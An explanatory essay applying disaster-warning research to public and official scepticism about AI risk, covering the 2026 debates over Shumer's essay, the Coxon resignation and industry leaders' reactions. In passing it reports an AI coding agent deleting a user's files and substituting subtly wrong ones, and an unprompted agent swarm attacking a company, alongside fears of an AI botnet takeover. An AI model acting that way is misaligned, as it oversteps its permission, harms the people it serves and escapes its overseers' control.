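# Why publics and officials discount warnings about hazards they cannot yet perceive

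## How people come to believe and act on a warning

Social scientists have studied responses to warnings since the 1950s, mostly for hurricanes, floods, tornadoes, volcanic eruptions and industrial accidents. They have repeatedly found that people seldom act on the first message. Those who warn about advanced artificial intelligence face a similar difficulty because most of their audience cannot yet perceive the hazard, and many people know AI mainly through an ordinary chatbot. The earlier findings come from other hazards, so it is unclear how far they apply to AI.

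The day before Hurricane Irma hit in September 2017, Kristin Bell of St. Pete Beach, Florida, visited a deserted beach a mile from her house and marvelled at the white sand and blue water, the television station WGNO reported. Although nothing in that description points to a hurricane, Bell heeded the warnings. She drained her pool to limit flooding, packed her photo albums and hard drives, and took two Labradors and some cats to a friend's house four miles inland. Amy Denius, in Islamorada, stayed put for the same storm. She did not dispute the forecast, at least in what she told reporters. She stayed because she felt safe in a concrete house on stilts and her husband, a fisherman, had a boat to look after.

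### The Protective Action Decision Model

The Protective Action Decision Model is the most widely used account of how people go from receiving a warning to acting on it. Lindell and Perry (2012) revised it in *The Protective Action Decision Model*, drawing on several decades of disaster research. The model starts from three kinds of input. Environmental cues are signs of the hazard that a person perceives directly, such as rising water. Social cues are other people's behaviour taken as a sign of danger or safety, such as neighbours loading their cars. Warnings are messages that travel from a source through some channel to a receiver.

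Hazards differ in the cues they offer. A tornado has a funnel cloud and a roar. The sea draws back before a tsunami, but people easily misread this cue. Ionizing radiation and some toxic chemicals give no cue, so anyone at risk from them depends entirely on warning messages.

Whatever the input, three things must happen before a person can weigh it.

- **Reception.** The message has to arrive. Mountains along parts of the Oregon coast block the signal of the official weather radio.
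- **Attention.** The person has to heed it, which depends on what they expect, what else occupies them and how intrusive the message is.
- **Comprehension.** The words have to mean something to them. Before a tornado struck Saragosa, Texas, an English-language radio station carried the warnings, and residents who listened to Spanish-language stations missed them. "Millirem" and "hypocenter" defeat many native speakers too.

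People judge a message that gets this far by how they perceive the threat, the available protective actions and the other parties involved. Disaster researchers usually define threat perception as the personal impacts people expect: death, injury, damage to property, and disruption of work and daily life. Past experience shapes these expectations, including experience of near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but by chance did not. Perceptions of a protective action include efficacy, the belief that the action works and that one can carry it out, as well as the cost, time and effort it requires. People also consider how expert the other parties are, how far to trust them, and who is responsible for protection. Lindell and Perry cite early research that attributed low rates of earthquake preparation to a belief that the federal government was chiefly responsible for coping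 with earthquakes. False alarms, warnings whose stated event did not happen in the stated place and time, may also reduce trust. A weaker response caused by earlier false alarms is called a cry-wolf effect, and how often it occurs is disputed.

Only then does the person decide, by way of five questions.

| Stage | The question | What an answer yields |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Is the threat real? | Belief in the threat |
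| Risk assessment | Do I need to protect myself? | Motivation to act |
| Search | What could I do? | A set of options |
| Assessment | Which option is best? | A plan |
| Implementation | Must I do it now? | The action |

Whitney Bartie, who lived near Cameron, Louisiana, had packed as Hurricane Audrey approached in June 1957, but he was waiting for someone to come and tell his family to go. His wife and five children died, and he sued the government over their deaths. In *Bartie v. United States*, Judge Hunter (1963) recounted that from Wednesday morning the Weather Bureau had urged people in low, exposed places to move to higher ground. It expected the storm's centre to reach the coast late on Thursday, and witnesses remembered a Wednesday night broadcast that included the phrase "you can rest well tonight". The storm sped up overnight, and at about five on Thursday morning Bartie woke to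 the sound of water under the house.

Lindell and Perry allow that some people skip parts of the sequence. A highly credible source, or one with the power to compel, may get people to leave without explaining anything. Most studies find that perceived risk predicts protective action, but some find no relation, and they write that it "still is not entirely clear" what moves people to protect themselves. The model is best read as a list of points where a response can stall. Evidence supports most of them, but there is no reliable way to predict which one will matter.

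### Why people check with others first

People who hear a warning look for confirmation before they act. They ring relatives, ask the neighbours what they plan to do and turn on the news. Disaster researchers call this milling, and it occurs whatever the hazard, the warning technology or the source, according to *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), a review of the field by the US National Academies. In *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, Mileti and Peek (2000) observed that people may wait for a second, third or even fourth official warning unless someone explains clearly why they need to hurry.

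Checking a warning before acting on it is reasonable, not a sign of stupidity or of panic, which both pairs of researchers consider rare. Leaving home takes money and effort, a single message may be wrong or meant for somebody else, and asking around is easy. Checking also lets people work out what the danger means for their own street. Lindell and Perry describe a loop in which a person who cannot answer one of the five questions looks for information, typically from a different source through a different channel, and then returns to the question. If the messages are vague or contradict each other, the loop can continue until it is too late to leave.

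Whether people believe a warning therefore depends heavily on what they find when they check it. Mileti and Peek noted that people are less likely to believe a flood warning on a sunny day, or when they do not see their neighbours leaving. The signs were mixed near Navarre Beach, Florida, in October 2026. A reporter for WSB-TV's *Hurricane Isaias* (2026) found heavy traffic heading north, but also dozens of people still on the beach despite evacuation orders, with dark clouds in the distance.

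A visitor can also confirm a warning. *My Battle with Audrey*, which Smith wrote within weeks of the 1957 storm, describes how she followed every radio and television report on the Wednesday. Her family left shortly before eleven that night, when their landlord came to say that water was covering a low place in the road and asked them to drive his wife to Creole, about 15 miles away. His visit gave them a sign of the hazard, a destination and a reason to go at once. After the storm, not a board remained of the houses where they had lived. One case proves little, but Bartie was waiting for just this sort of visit.

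### Three kinds of discounting

People discount a warning when they give it less weight than the evidence supports, whether in what they believe, what they expect to happen to them, or what they do. Mileti and Peek treat belief, personalization and response as separate stages, and it helps to distinguish failures at each one.

*Disbelief* means not accepting that the threat is real. As Hurricane Melissa approached in October 2025, some Jamaicans said they would believe it when they saw it, according to the Jamaica Observer's *‘Not our first hurricane’* (2025). Researchers ask people whether they thought the danger was real and compare the answers with what they did. People who believe more strongly in the threat tend to respond more strongly to floods, eruptions, hurricanes, earthquakes, chemical spills and nuclear accidents. But many of these interviews take place after the event, when people's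 memories of what they believed may have shifted to match what they did.

*Belief without personal expectation* means accepting that the event will come but not expecting to be hurt by it. Bartie's lawyers argued that the family ignored the call to seek higher ground because they thought they were already on it. Researchers measure this by asking people how likely they think it is that surge, flooding or wind will injure them or their family, destroy their property, or cut off their job, power or water. Someone who believes the storm is coming but rates these consequences as unlikely fits the pattern.

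*Expectation without action* means expecting harm and still not taking protective steps. It is measured by behaviour, such as whether and when people left and what they bought or bolted down. The National Academies' review measures the time between receiving an alert and starting to act. Surveys often ask about intentions instead, but these are a weaker guide because people who mean to leave may have no car, no safe route or a child still at school.

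Behaviour alone cannot show which of the three is at work. Before Hurricane Melissa, an evacuation bus in Port Royal, Jamaica, waited for nearly two hours with one passenger, Margaret Parkes, 62. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Few leaving flood-prone Port Royal, other areas as Hurricane Melissa Looms* (2025) reports her saying that she was leaving because of a medical condition and would otherwise have stayed like everyone else. Anyone judging belief by who boarded the bus would conclude that she believed the warning and her neighbours doubted it, and could be wrong about all of them. People can also overreact. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, more than ten times as many people evacuated as officials had advised to go, and 83% of those who left cited confusing and conflicting information as a reason.

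Nor is every person who stays discounting anything. The cost-loss rule, a standard result in decision theory, is to protect when the probability of the event, *p*, exceeds the cost of protection, *C*, divided by the loss it prevents, *L*:

*p* > *C* / *L*

If leaving costs a household $500 and would prevent a loss of $50,000, it should leave at any probability above 1%. Denius's boat raised her cost of leaving, and her concrete house lowered the loss she expected to avoid, though she may have been wrong about the house. Leaving therefore made sense to her only at a higher probability than it did to Bell. It is not clear that Bartie discounted the warning, because his plan to leave at dawn on Thursday fitted a forecast of landfall late that day. Hunter concluded that the advisories, though technically more than adequate, failed to convey urgency in the form in which coastal people received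 them.

Saying that people discount a warning also assumes that someone knows how much weight it deserved. Hurricane forecasts have a track record. An expert told Hunter's court that in the five years before 1957, forecasts made a day ahead had misplaced storms by an average of 100 to 120 miles. With enough past forecasts, one can also check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Nobody has a comparable record for a catastrophe caused by AI, so part of the dispute is whether a doubtful listener is discounting the warning or weighing it fairly.

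### What an AI warning consists of

Suppose a researcher warns that the best AI models can already find serious flaws in widely used software, that they are quickly getting better at it, and that criminals will soon use this skill to shut down hospitals. The warning combines claims about present models, the trend and future harm.

The claim about present models concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date, whether or not their makers have released them. Most people have instead used consumer tools, which are AI products as offered to ordinary users, often in a free or default version. The gap in capability between the two may be small or large, and someone who has used only a consumer tool cannot easily tell which.

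The claim about the trend concerns the capability trajectory, the measured change over time in what the best AI models can do. The research organisation METR devised one common measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, so a model with a time horizon of two hours at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours. A claim about the trend needs past measurements and a reason to expect the trend to continue. If the quantity keeps doubling, people also tend to underestimate its growth, an error known as exponential growth bias.

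The claim about harm covers who would be hurt if the trend continues, how, and why existing defences would fail. It relies more on argument and less on observation than the other claims in the warning.

A listener can accept any of these and balk at the next. Let *A* be the claim about present models, *B* the trend and *C* the harm. The probability that the whole chain holds is

P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) × P(*C* given *A* and *B*)

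Multiplying made-up probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 gives about 0.32. Someone who agrees about the technology but lowers the last figure, for the claim about harm, to 0.1 gets about 0.06, roughly a fifth as much. The product is a minimum for the total risk, since similar harm could happen in another way. A pollster who asks only whether people "believe the warnings about AI" cannot distinguish people who doubt the harm from people who doubt that the models are any good.

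Mileti and Peek held that the principles of warning response stay constant across hazards as different as floods and toxic chemicals, which is some reason to expect them to apply to AI, although those warnings concern emergencies. The National Academies' review lists five things that help a warning produce timely action: the hazard and its consequences, the location, the time, guidance on what to do, and the source. A general warning about advanced AI can include a hazard and a source, but it has no location, its timing is loose, and it is hard to say what a schoolteacher or a plumber should do in response. A closer parallel may be the long-range earthquake forecast, such as a 67% chance of a damaging quake within 30 years. Lindell and Perry wrote that without a deadline people put off preparing and seeking information, and tend to watch passively until disaster strikes. Applying these findings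 to AI is an inference, since none of these researchers studied AI warnings.

Officials receive warnings before they issue them. In Mileti and Peek's account of a nuclear accident, plant staff detect the problem, but state, county or city officials usually decide whether to warn the public. An official who doubts the first message, or waits for a second, delays the public warning.

Where people do discount warnings about advanced AI, there are three rival explanations. People may judge the hazard by the consumer tools they have used, taking an ordinary chatbot as evidence of how dangerous advanced AI could be. The people giving the warnings may not have earned trust, because of their past predictions, their interests or their disagreements with one another. Or people may believe the warning but see nothing useful they could do about it.

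## The view that people judge AI by the tools they have used

People who hold this view do not usually think the doubters are foolish. Someone who knows AI only as a chatbot that helps with recipes and emails and sometimes makes mistakes might reasonably find the warnings exaggerated.

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, made an early version of this argument in December 2023. When he asked audiences which version of ChatGPT they had used, almost everyone raised a hand for the free one and almost no one for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, which ChatGPT users had to pay for (quoted in Willison, 2023). Mollick blamed OpenAI's choice to give away the "bad" AI, and thought it explained why AI seemed a huge deal to a small minority and drew "a shrug from everyone else". The link to people's beliefs was his own guess, since the show of hands measured only what they had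 used.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later directed AI at Tesla, gave a fuller version of this view in April 2026, in a post on X that Thread Reader reproduces. He saw a "growing gap in understanding of AI capability" and offered two reasons for it. First, many people had tried free ChatGPT at some point in the previous year and let it shape their views "a little too much". Second, the best models had improved most in programming, mathematics and research, and much less in the searching, writing and advice that most people want, so paying for them would not necessarily have changed people's minds. The people most struck by AI paid for the best agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, and used them for technical work. They had watched a model solve programming problems that would normally take days or weeks, while others were watching clips of ChatGPT's voice mode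 failing to work out whether to walk or drive to a car wash.

The most widely read statement of the view is "Something Big Is Happening" by Matt Shumer, who runs OthersideAI, an AI writing assistant company. He posted it on X on 10 February 2026 (Quillette, *Keep Calm and Adapt*, 2026). Fortune's AI editor, Kahn (2026), reported in *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers* that the post was viewed more than 55 million times in 24 hours.

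In the version of *Something big is happening in AI* shortened for Fortune, Shumer (2026) compared the present to February 2020, when people stockpiling toilet paper looked like cranks, about three weeks before the whole world changed. He placed AI in the "this seems overblown" phase of something "much, much bigger than Covid". His main evidence was his own job. He would describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and return to find it finished, usually with nothing to correct. He granted that people who tried ChatGPT in 2023 or early 2024 and were unimpressed "were right". But most people, he wrote, still used free versions that were "over a year behind" the paid ones, and judging AI by those was "like evaluating the state of smartphones by using a flip phone". He called the gap dangerous because it kept people from preparing.

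If the view is right, it applies to many people. *No one can agree on whether AI is the next big thing*, Eadicicco's CNN report on the argument over Shumer's essay, cited a June 2025 estimate that only 3% of AI users were paying subscribers. The estimate came from Menlo Ventures, an investor in the AI company Anthropic.

### How far behind free tools are

Shumer sells AI products and gave no source for "over a year". OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Free users got the fast variant, GPT-5.2 Instant, by default and could turn on slower reasoning from a menu. The free default in ChatGPT, the product Shumer named, was therefore two months old when he posted his essay, and it belonged to the same GPT-5.2 family that he was telling readers to pay $20 a month for.

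Judging by release dates, Shumer was wrong about ChatGPT's text chat, but he would have been closer to the truth about its voice mode. Willison (2026) pointed out in April that voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model, with a self-reported knowledge cutoff of April 2024. He added that few people would guess this, because it feels like the AI you can talk to should be the smartest.

Shumer may well have meant a lag in ability, since a small new model may do no better on hard tasks than a large one from the year before, but he offered no measurement. In *Fact checking AI claims*, Weeks listed the figure among the things Shumer got right, also without a source. The experts Eadicicco interviewed disagreed about the size of the gap. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, compared free tools to an eager but inexperienced intern and paid tools to a seasoned one. James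 Landay of Stanford saw no big difference, partly because companies keep moving advanced features to the free tier.

OpenAI changed what free users get several times later in the year. In July it released GPT-5.6 in three versions and kept the flagship, Sol, for paying customers. Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) reported that free users stayed on an older model in ordinary chat. In August OpenAI moved them to Luna, the smallest version. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) presented this as an expansion, with unlimited text chats and a button for harder questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users* correctly objected that the button only made Luna think for longer, so free users had lost all access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models. OpenAI replied, also correctly, that Luna was better than the free default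 it replaced.

From 8 October 2026, free users got GPT-6 Luna, most paying subscribers got GPT-6 Sol, and those who chose the top "Pro" setting got GPT-6 Astra. MacRumors (2026) reported that OpenAI brought a version of the newer GPT-6.2 Sol to ordinary chat on 23 November. Free users therefore have a recent but small model, whereas Shumer complained that free tools were out of date.

Someone asking everyday questions might hardly notice the difference. OpenAI tested the August models on prompts about finance, medicine and law, and counted answers with at least one factual error. Compared with the old free default, Luna gave about 62% fewer such answers and Sol about 68% fewer. If the old model made errors in ten of every hundred answers, Luna would make them in about four and Sol in about three. This supports Karpathy's version of the view more than Shumer's: a subscription makes little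 difference on ordinary questions, and the large differences appear in work that most people never give a chatbot.

### Learning from what one has seen

Psychologists call choices based on outcomes a person has encountered, rather than on stated probabilities, decisions from experience. A doctor who has prescribed a drug two hundred times without trouble may worry less about it than a patient who has read that it harms one person in a thousand.

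In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) compared choices based on description with choices based on experience among 100 students. Half read about pairs of gambles with the probabilities written out. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen. Each press drew one outcome from the gamble behind the button, and students could press as often as they liked before making one choice that counted.

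One pair of options was a certain loss of 3 or a 10% chance of losing 32, which is an average loss of 3.2. Of the students who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had learned by pressing buttons. Rare gains also had less influence on the button-pressers. Given a choice between a certain gain of 3 and a 10% chance of winning 32, 48% of readers took the gamble, compared with 20% of button-pressers.

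Part of the reason is that students tried each button only a few times. The typical student pressed about 15 times in all, or seven or eight times per button. The large loss came up 10% of the time, so a student who pressed its button seven times had about a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing any sign that it existed.

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *Decisions from Experience = Sampling Error + Prospect Theory*, concluded that these small, unlucky samples explained almost the whole result. On their account, people weigh what they have seen sensibly enough, but go wrong because they have seen too little. If Fox and Hadar are right, showing people what the best AI models do should change their minds, but a demonstration would have less effect if people also give too little weight to rare events they have seen.

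People at risk of floods show a similar pattern outside the laboratory, although many of them have seen a flood. For *Hazard and Choice Perception in Flood Plain Management*, the geographer Kates (1962) interviewed people who lived or ran businesses on American flood plains, mainly in LaFollette, Tennessee. He described them as "very much prisoners of their experience". They thought it worth planning only for losses up to the level of the floods they remembered. Past floods had taught them that floods happen, but had also led them to underestimate how bad floods could get.

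In July 2021, floods killed 184 people in two western German states. *Performance of the flood warning system in Germany in July 2021* (Thieken, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) reports an online survey of 1,315 affected residents. In North Rhine-Westphalia, 35% of respondents had received no warning, as had 29% in Rhineland-Palatinate. Of those who were warned, 85% did not expect very severe flooding. Together, these figures imply that about one respondent in ten had received a warning and expected very severe flooding.

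Kates would probably have predicted this result, but the survey does not prove him right. Thieken and colleagues also found that official warnings and media reports contained poor advice, and 46% of the people warned said they had not known how to protect themselves. Residents who expected a modest flood may have been remembering the last one, or they may have received a warning that did not indicate how large the flood would be. The survey also relied on residents' memories.

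By the same reasoning, if someone whose worst experience of AI is a made-up book title were warned that AI could do serious harm, they would imagine more frequent and worse errors of that kind. They would accept that a hazard exists but underestimate it, as Kates's interviewees did.

### A risk that doubles

Personal experience is an especially poor guide when a risk is growing. Suppose the yearly chance of some disaster starts at 0.1% and doubles every year, so that it reaches 1.6% in the fifth year. The chance of getting through all five years without one is

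0.999 × 0.998 × 0.996 × 0.992 × 0.984 ≈ 0.969

If a thousand towns each face this risk separately, about 97% of them have seen nothing. Over the next three years the yearly risk is 3.2%, 6.4% and 12.8%, and the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (0.968 × 0.936 × 0.872) ≈ 0.21

A town with no disasters on record now has about a one in five chance of one within three years. Its residents' expectations depend on how they extrapolate from the past.

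| How they extend the past | Yearly risk they assume | Risk over three years |
|---|---|---|
| It has never happened, so it won't | 0% | 0% |
| The average of the five years continues | 0.62% | 1.8% |
| The fifth year's risk stays the same | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| The latest rise, 0.8 points, repeats each year | 2.4%, 3.2%, 4.0% | 9.3% |
| The risk goes on doubling | 3.2%, 6.4%, 12.8% | 21% |

Five years without a disaster provide very little evidence about whether this risk is doubling or doesn't exist. Someone who began by giving each possibility a 50% chance should still give the doubling about 49% afterward. Most people would surely feel more reassured than that.

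A catastrophe that struck every town at once would be even harder to learn from, because there is a 97% chance that no one would have seen it happen. If each town's risk were separate, the 3% that had been struck could warn the others.

The example cannot show that the risk from AI is doubling. Five quiet years fit a constant risk of 0.1% at least as well, so anyone giving the warning needs evidence beyond the record of harm. Measurements of what models can do could provide some, but a model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous.

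Even people who see the figures tend to underestimate how fast they will grow, an error called exponential growth bias. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, gave people series such as a pollution index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked them to estimate its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is around 22,000. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not improve their estimates, and neither did everyday experience with growth.

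Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) had more success in *Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing*, which reports three studies of Americans in late March 2020, while COVID-19 was spreading fast. In the first, participants saw the growth in cases as closer to a straight line than it was, and conservatives made this error more than liberals did. In the other two, telling people about the error and instructing them to avoid it raised both their estimates of the growth and their support for social distancing.

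The two findings may be compatible, since an instruction can raise people's estimates and still leave them far too low. Participants in 2020 also had advantages that an audience for AI warnings lacks, because they knew what a case was and could look up the number of cases every day. Lammers and colleagues also measured support for a policy, which is easier to give than a change in behaviour.

### Why casual use is a poor sample of AI

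Someone who has chatted with a free tool a few hundred times has far more experience than the students, who pressed a button 15 times. But more chats of the same kind do not make the sample more representative.

Some of the experience people use to judge AI is old. In *AI Is Not Covid*, Coogan criticized Shumer's comparison but agreed with him that many people still think of AI as the thing that draws hands with six fingers and makes up facts. In early 2026 Weeks cited METR's finding that the time horizon of AI models was doubling roughly every seven months. At that pace, someone who gave up on ChatGPT two years earlier had missed more than three doublings, or about an elevenfold increase in time horizon. Marcus cautioned in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views* that such figures were for a 50% success rate on coding tasks. An elevenfold increase in coding therefore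 need not mean one elsewhere.

Most of the questions people ask are also too easy to show the difference between a good model and a better one. Suppose one model gets 97% of everyday questions right and another gets 99%. Over 50 questions, a user would expect one or two mistakes from the weaker model and perhaps none from the stronger, a difference they would hardly notice. Now suppose the first model succeeds at 5% of hard technical tasks and the second at 60%. Five attempts with each would usually show which was better, but few people have five such tasks, and fewer could judge the results.

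AI models' abilities are also uneven. A model that cannot work out how to get to a car wash can still find security holes in an operating system. Karpathy gave two reasons. Companies train models by rewarding them for success, which is simple when a program either passes its tests or fails them and much harder when the output is an essay. Companies also put their effort where business customers pay most. In people, these abilities tend to go together, so it is sensible to judge one by the other. A viewer who judges an AI model this way from a genuine clip of a silly mistake can draw the wrong conclusion about everything else it does.

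The public cannot gain experience of an unreleased AI system by using the ones already available. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) records that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. ChatGPT came out that November running on an older model, GPT-3.5, and the public first got GPT-4 in March 2023. People who first tried ChatGPT that winter were judging a system whose successor already existed. Outsiders have to rely largely on what a company tells them about its unreleased models, so their judgment of those models also depends on how much they trust the company.

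Enthusiasts also judge AI from a skewed sample. The post Karpathy was replying to claimed that people's awe at AI is "perfectly correlated" with how much they use it to code. If that is roughly right, the most impressed people have seen AI mainly where it is best. They also sometimes misjudge their own experience. METR found that developers using early 2025 tools took 19% longer to do their work, as Eadicicco reported, and Marcus noted that coders sometimes believed they had gained time when they had lost it. Marcus also cited the journalist Kelsey Piper, who found Anthropic's coding agent sometimes perfect and sometimes maddening. It once deleted sound files that she had a teacher's permission to use and replaced them with subtly wrong ones.

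The view that people judge AI by what they have used therefore explains some of the alarm as well as some of the doubt. If it is right, people who move to stronger tools, or use them for harder work, should come to take the warnings more seriously. Karpathy passed on a related suggestion that the agent OpenClaw drew so much attention because it gave many non-technical people their first experience of the latest agents. This evidence is anecdotal, and surveys are needed to test the prediction properly.

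### The comparison with February 2020

Shumer compared the position of programmers to that of Wuhan in February 2020. He wrote that people in his field were reporting what had already happened in their own jobs, rather than making predictions, and warning everyone else that they were next. The argument depends on how well one case predicts the others. A virus that infects people in Wuhan will infect people in Milan, because their bodies are alike. It is far less clear whether AI's success in programming predicts its success in law or medicine.

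Kahn thought AI's progress in coding was a poor guide to how it would do in other work. Code that is bad enough will not run, and an agent can test its own work, so companies can train coding models automatically on a huge scale. There are "no compilers for law", he wrote, and no quick test for a medical treatment plan or a marketing campaign. He accepted that the best models of late 2025 had matched human experts on GDPval, an OpenAI test covering a wide range of professional tasks. But the human experts who graded the results agreed with one another only about 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. Few companies would hand over important work if they could not reliably tell a good result from a bad one.

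This is the best of the objections, but it has limits. Because the grading is noisy, the models could as easily be better than their scores suggest as worse. Kahn was also writing about models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced. And he still expected AI to transform knowledge work massively by 2029, so he disagreed with Shumer only about tone and a few years of timing.

Several critics said that nothing in an economy spreads as fast as a virus. Weeks pointed out that electricity took 50 years to transform manufacturing and that the internet took more than 20 to have its effect. Morgan Stanley needed two years to take an AI assistant from pilot to full use by its financial advisers, and in a 2026 PwC survey 56% of companies investing in AI reported no return. Pavón's *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* lists regulation, procurement, liability, and the inertia of large organisations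 as obstacles to adoption.

This objection is strong against a warning about jobs, which is what Shumer's essay mostly is, because jobs can only change as fast as employers do. It is much weaker against a warning about misuse, since a criminal can use a model to break into a hospital's network without waiting for an organization to approve and buy it. Shumer's defenders can make that reply, but they would then be defending a warning about a different harm from the one most of his essay discusses.

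Coogan's complaint was mathematical. COVID cases did not follow an exponential curve, he argued, but a logistic one, which rises steeply and then levels off as the virus runs out of people to infect. AI would meet limits of its own and feel more like a series of such curves, with time to adjust between them. For a quantity *N* with a ceiling *K*, logistic growth follows

growth per unit of time = *r* × *N* × (1 − *N*/*K*)

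where *r* is the growth rate when *N* is small. At 1% of the ceiling, the quantity is still growing at 99% of the full exponential rate. So the early part of the curve gives almost no clue to how high the ceiling is, and knowing that there must be one does not help much. Coogan himself allowed that AI was growing exponentially for now. The pandemic, for that matter, did its damage despite having a ceiling.

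Coogan's argument about who is exposed was stronger. Anyone could catch COVID, so it made sense to warn everyone. But patients still want a surgeon to operate on them, and Coogan could not see what his friends outside technology were supposed to do in February 2026 with the news that coding agents had become very good. One reader of his newsletter suggested imagining a COVID that infected people through their computer screens. That comparison seems about right if the harm is lost office work, in which case a general alarm warns many people who are not exposed. But surgeons are as exposed as anyone else to an attack on a hospital or a power grid.

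Other critics objected to the comparison's effect on readers. Weeks wrote that it makes scepticism feel like "dangerous denial". Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing*, argued that opening with a pandemic that killed millions inevitably spreads fear, and that frightened voters push legislators to clamp down on a useful technology. They credited Shumer with saying afterwards that he had not meant to scare people. A warning's truth doesn't depend on whether it frightens people, but Weeks's point is about evidence, because Shumer chose an alarm that turned out to be right. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and the people who thought that warning overblown felt the same as the doubters of February 2020. Quillette placed Shumer's essay in a long history of fears about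 new technology. If warnings seem overblown both before real disasters and before imaginary ones, people can't use that feeling to tell which kind they face.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of systems like ChatGPT, called the essay "weaponized hype" and said that Shumer gave no data for his claim that the finished apps were usually perfect. He also brought up Shumer's record. In 2024 AI researchers accused Shumer of exaggerating the performance of his company's model, and he apologised. That record is a reason to distrust Shumer, and distrust of the messenger is a rival explanation of why people discount such warnings. But Marcus agreed that something had changed in the latest systems, and quoted a friend who thought them more dangerous because they are nearly right, so people stop checking.

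Pavón wrote that COVID "didn't need a 5,000-word essay" to convince anyone it was real. That was true by the end of March 2020, but in February, people in countries the virus had barely reached had to warn their neighbours using foreign news reports and the arithmetic of doubling. People who warn about AI say they are in the same position, and they have a case as far as the arithmetic goes. But people warning about COVID in February 2020 could also point to a count of the dead. Those who give the gravest warnings about AI have no such count for the catastrophes they describe, only measurements of what the models can do.

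## The view that the people giving the warnings have not earned belief

Someone can use the best AI models every day and still doubt the warnings about them, because many of the best-known warnings come from people who build and sell those models. On this view, the doubters are weighing the evidence correctly rather than discounting the warnings, because a warning deserves little weight if its source deserves little belief.

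### The warnings of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had trained models for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said he was leaving the industry. He wrote on X that the two companies were racing towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

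Coxon's argument was narrower than the headlines. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, but had not called it fake. Coxon said researchers could see the hazards and carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI's aims in line with people's, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

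Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and on 12 September he called for the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside every leading company, agreeing limits among companies in democratic countries, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) reports that Elon Musk,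 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed him.

On 14 September, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, according to *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (ABC News, 2026). Two days later, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported that Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, had suggested that someone "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) described Congress as too divided to act.

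The wider public was more receptive. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covers a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted the AI leaders' warning. Distrust of the source therefore seems to explain the reactions of some officials and commentators better than it explains those of most people.

### The case against the messengers

In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) complained that technology leaders had warned of a jobs bloodbath, imminent "unimaginable risks" and a loss of control, and that none of it had happened. He also cited failed promises by Bill Gates, who said in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, and Musk, who said fifteen years ago that a man would walk on Mars within ten. A wrong prediction about spam is little reason to doubt Hubinger. But promises and warnings can both rest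 on the belief that a technology will soon be very powerful, so a habit of overrating technology counts against both. Amodei conceded part of this in January 2026, when he said that the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 often used exaggerated language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Jones also argued that the companies profit from frightening people through what he called "criti-hype", exaggerated self-criticism that advertises a product's power. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when the September warnings came out, and Jones wrote that he could no longer tell whether a new catastrophe was real or whether a share offering "lurks around the corner".

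Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a milder version of the charge, which is harder to answer. He thinks that Amodei sincerely believes what he says, but that he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share offering and that every part of his plan would benefit Anthropic. For example, Amodei wants the government to require the whole industry to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. A person can sincerely conclude that the safest policy is one that also suits his company.

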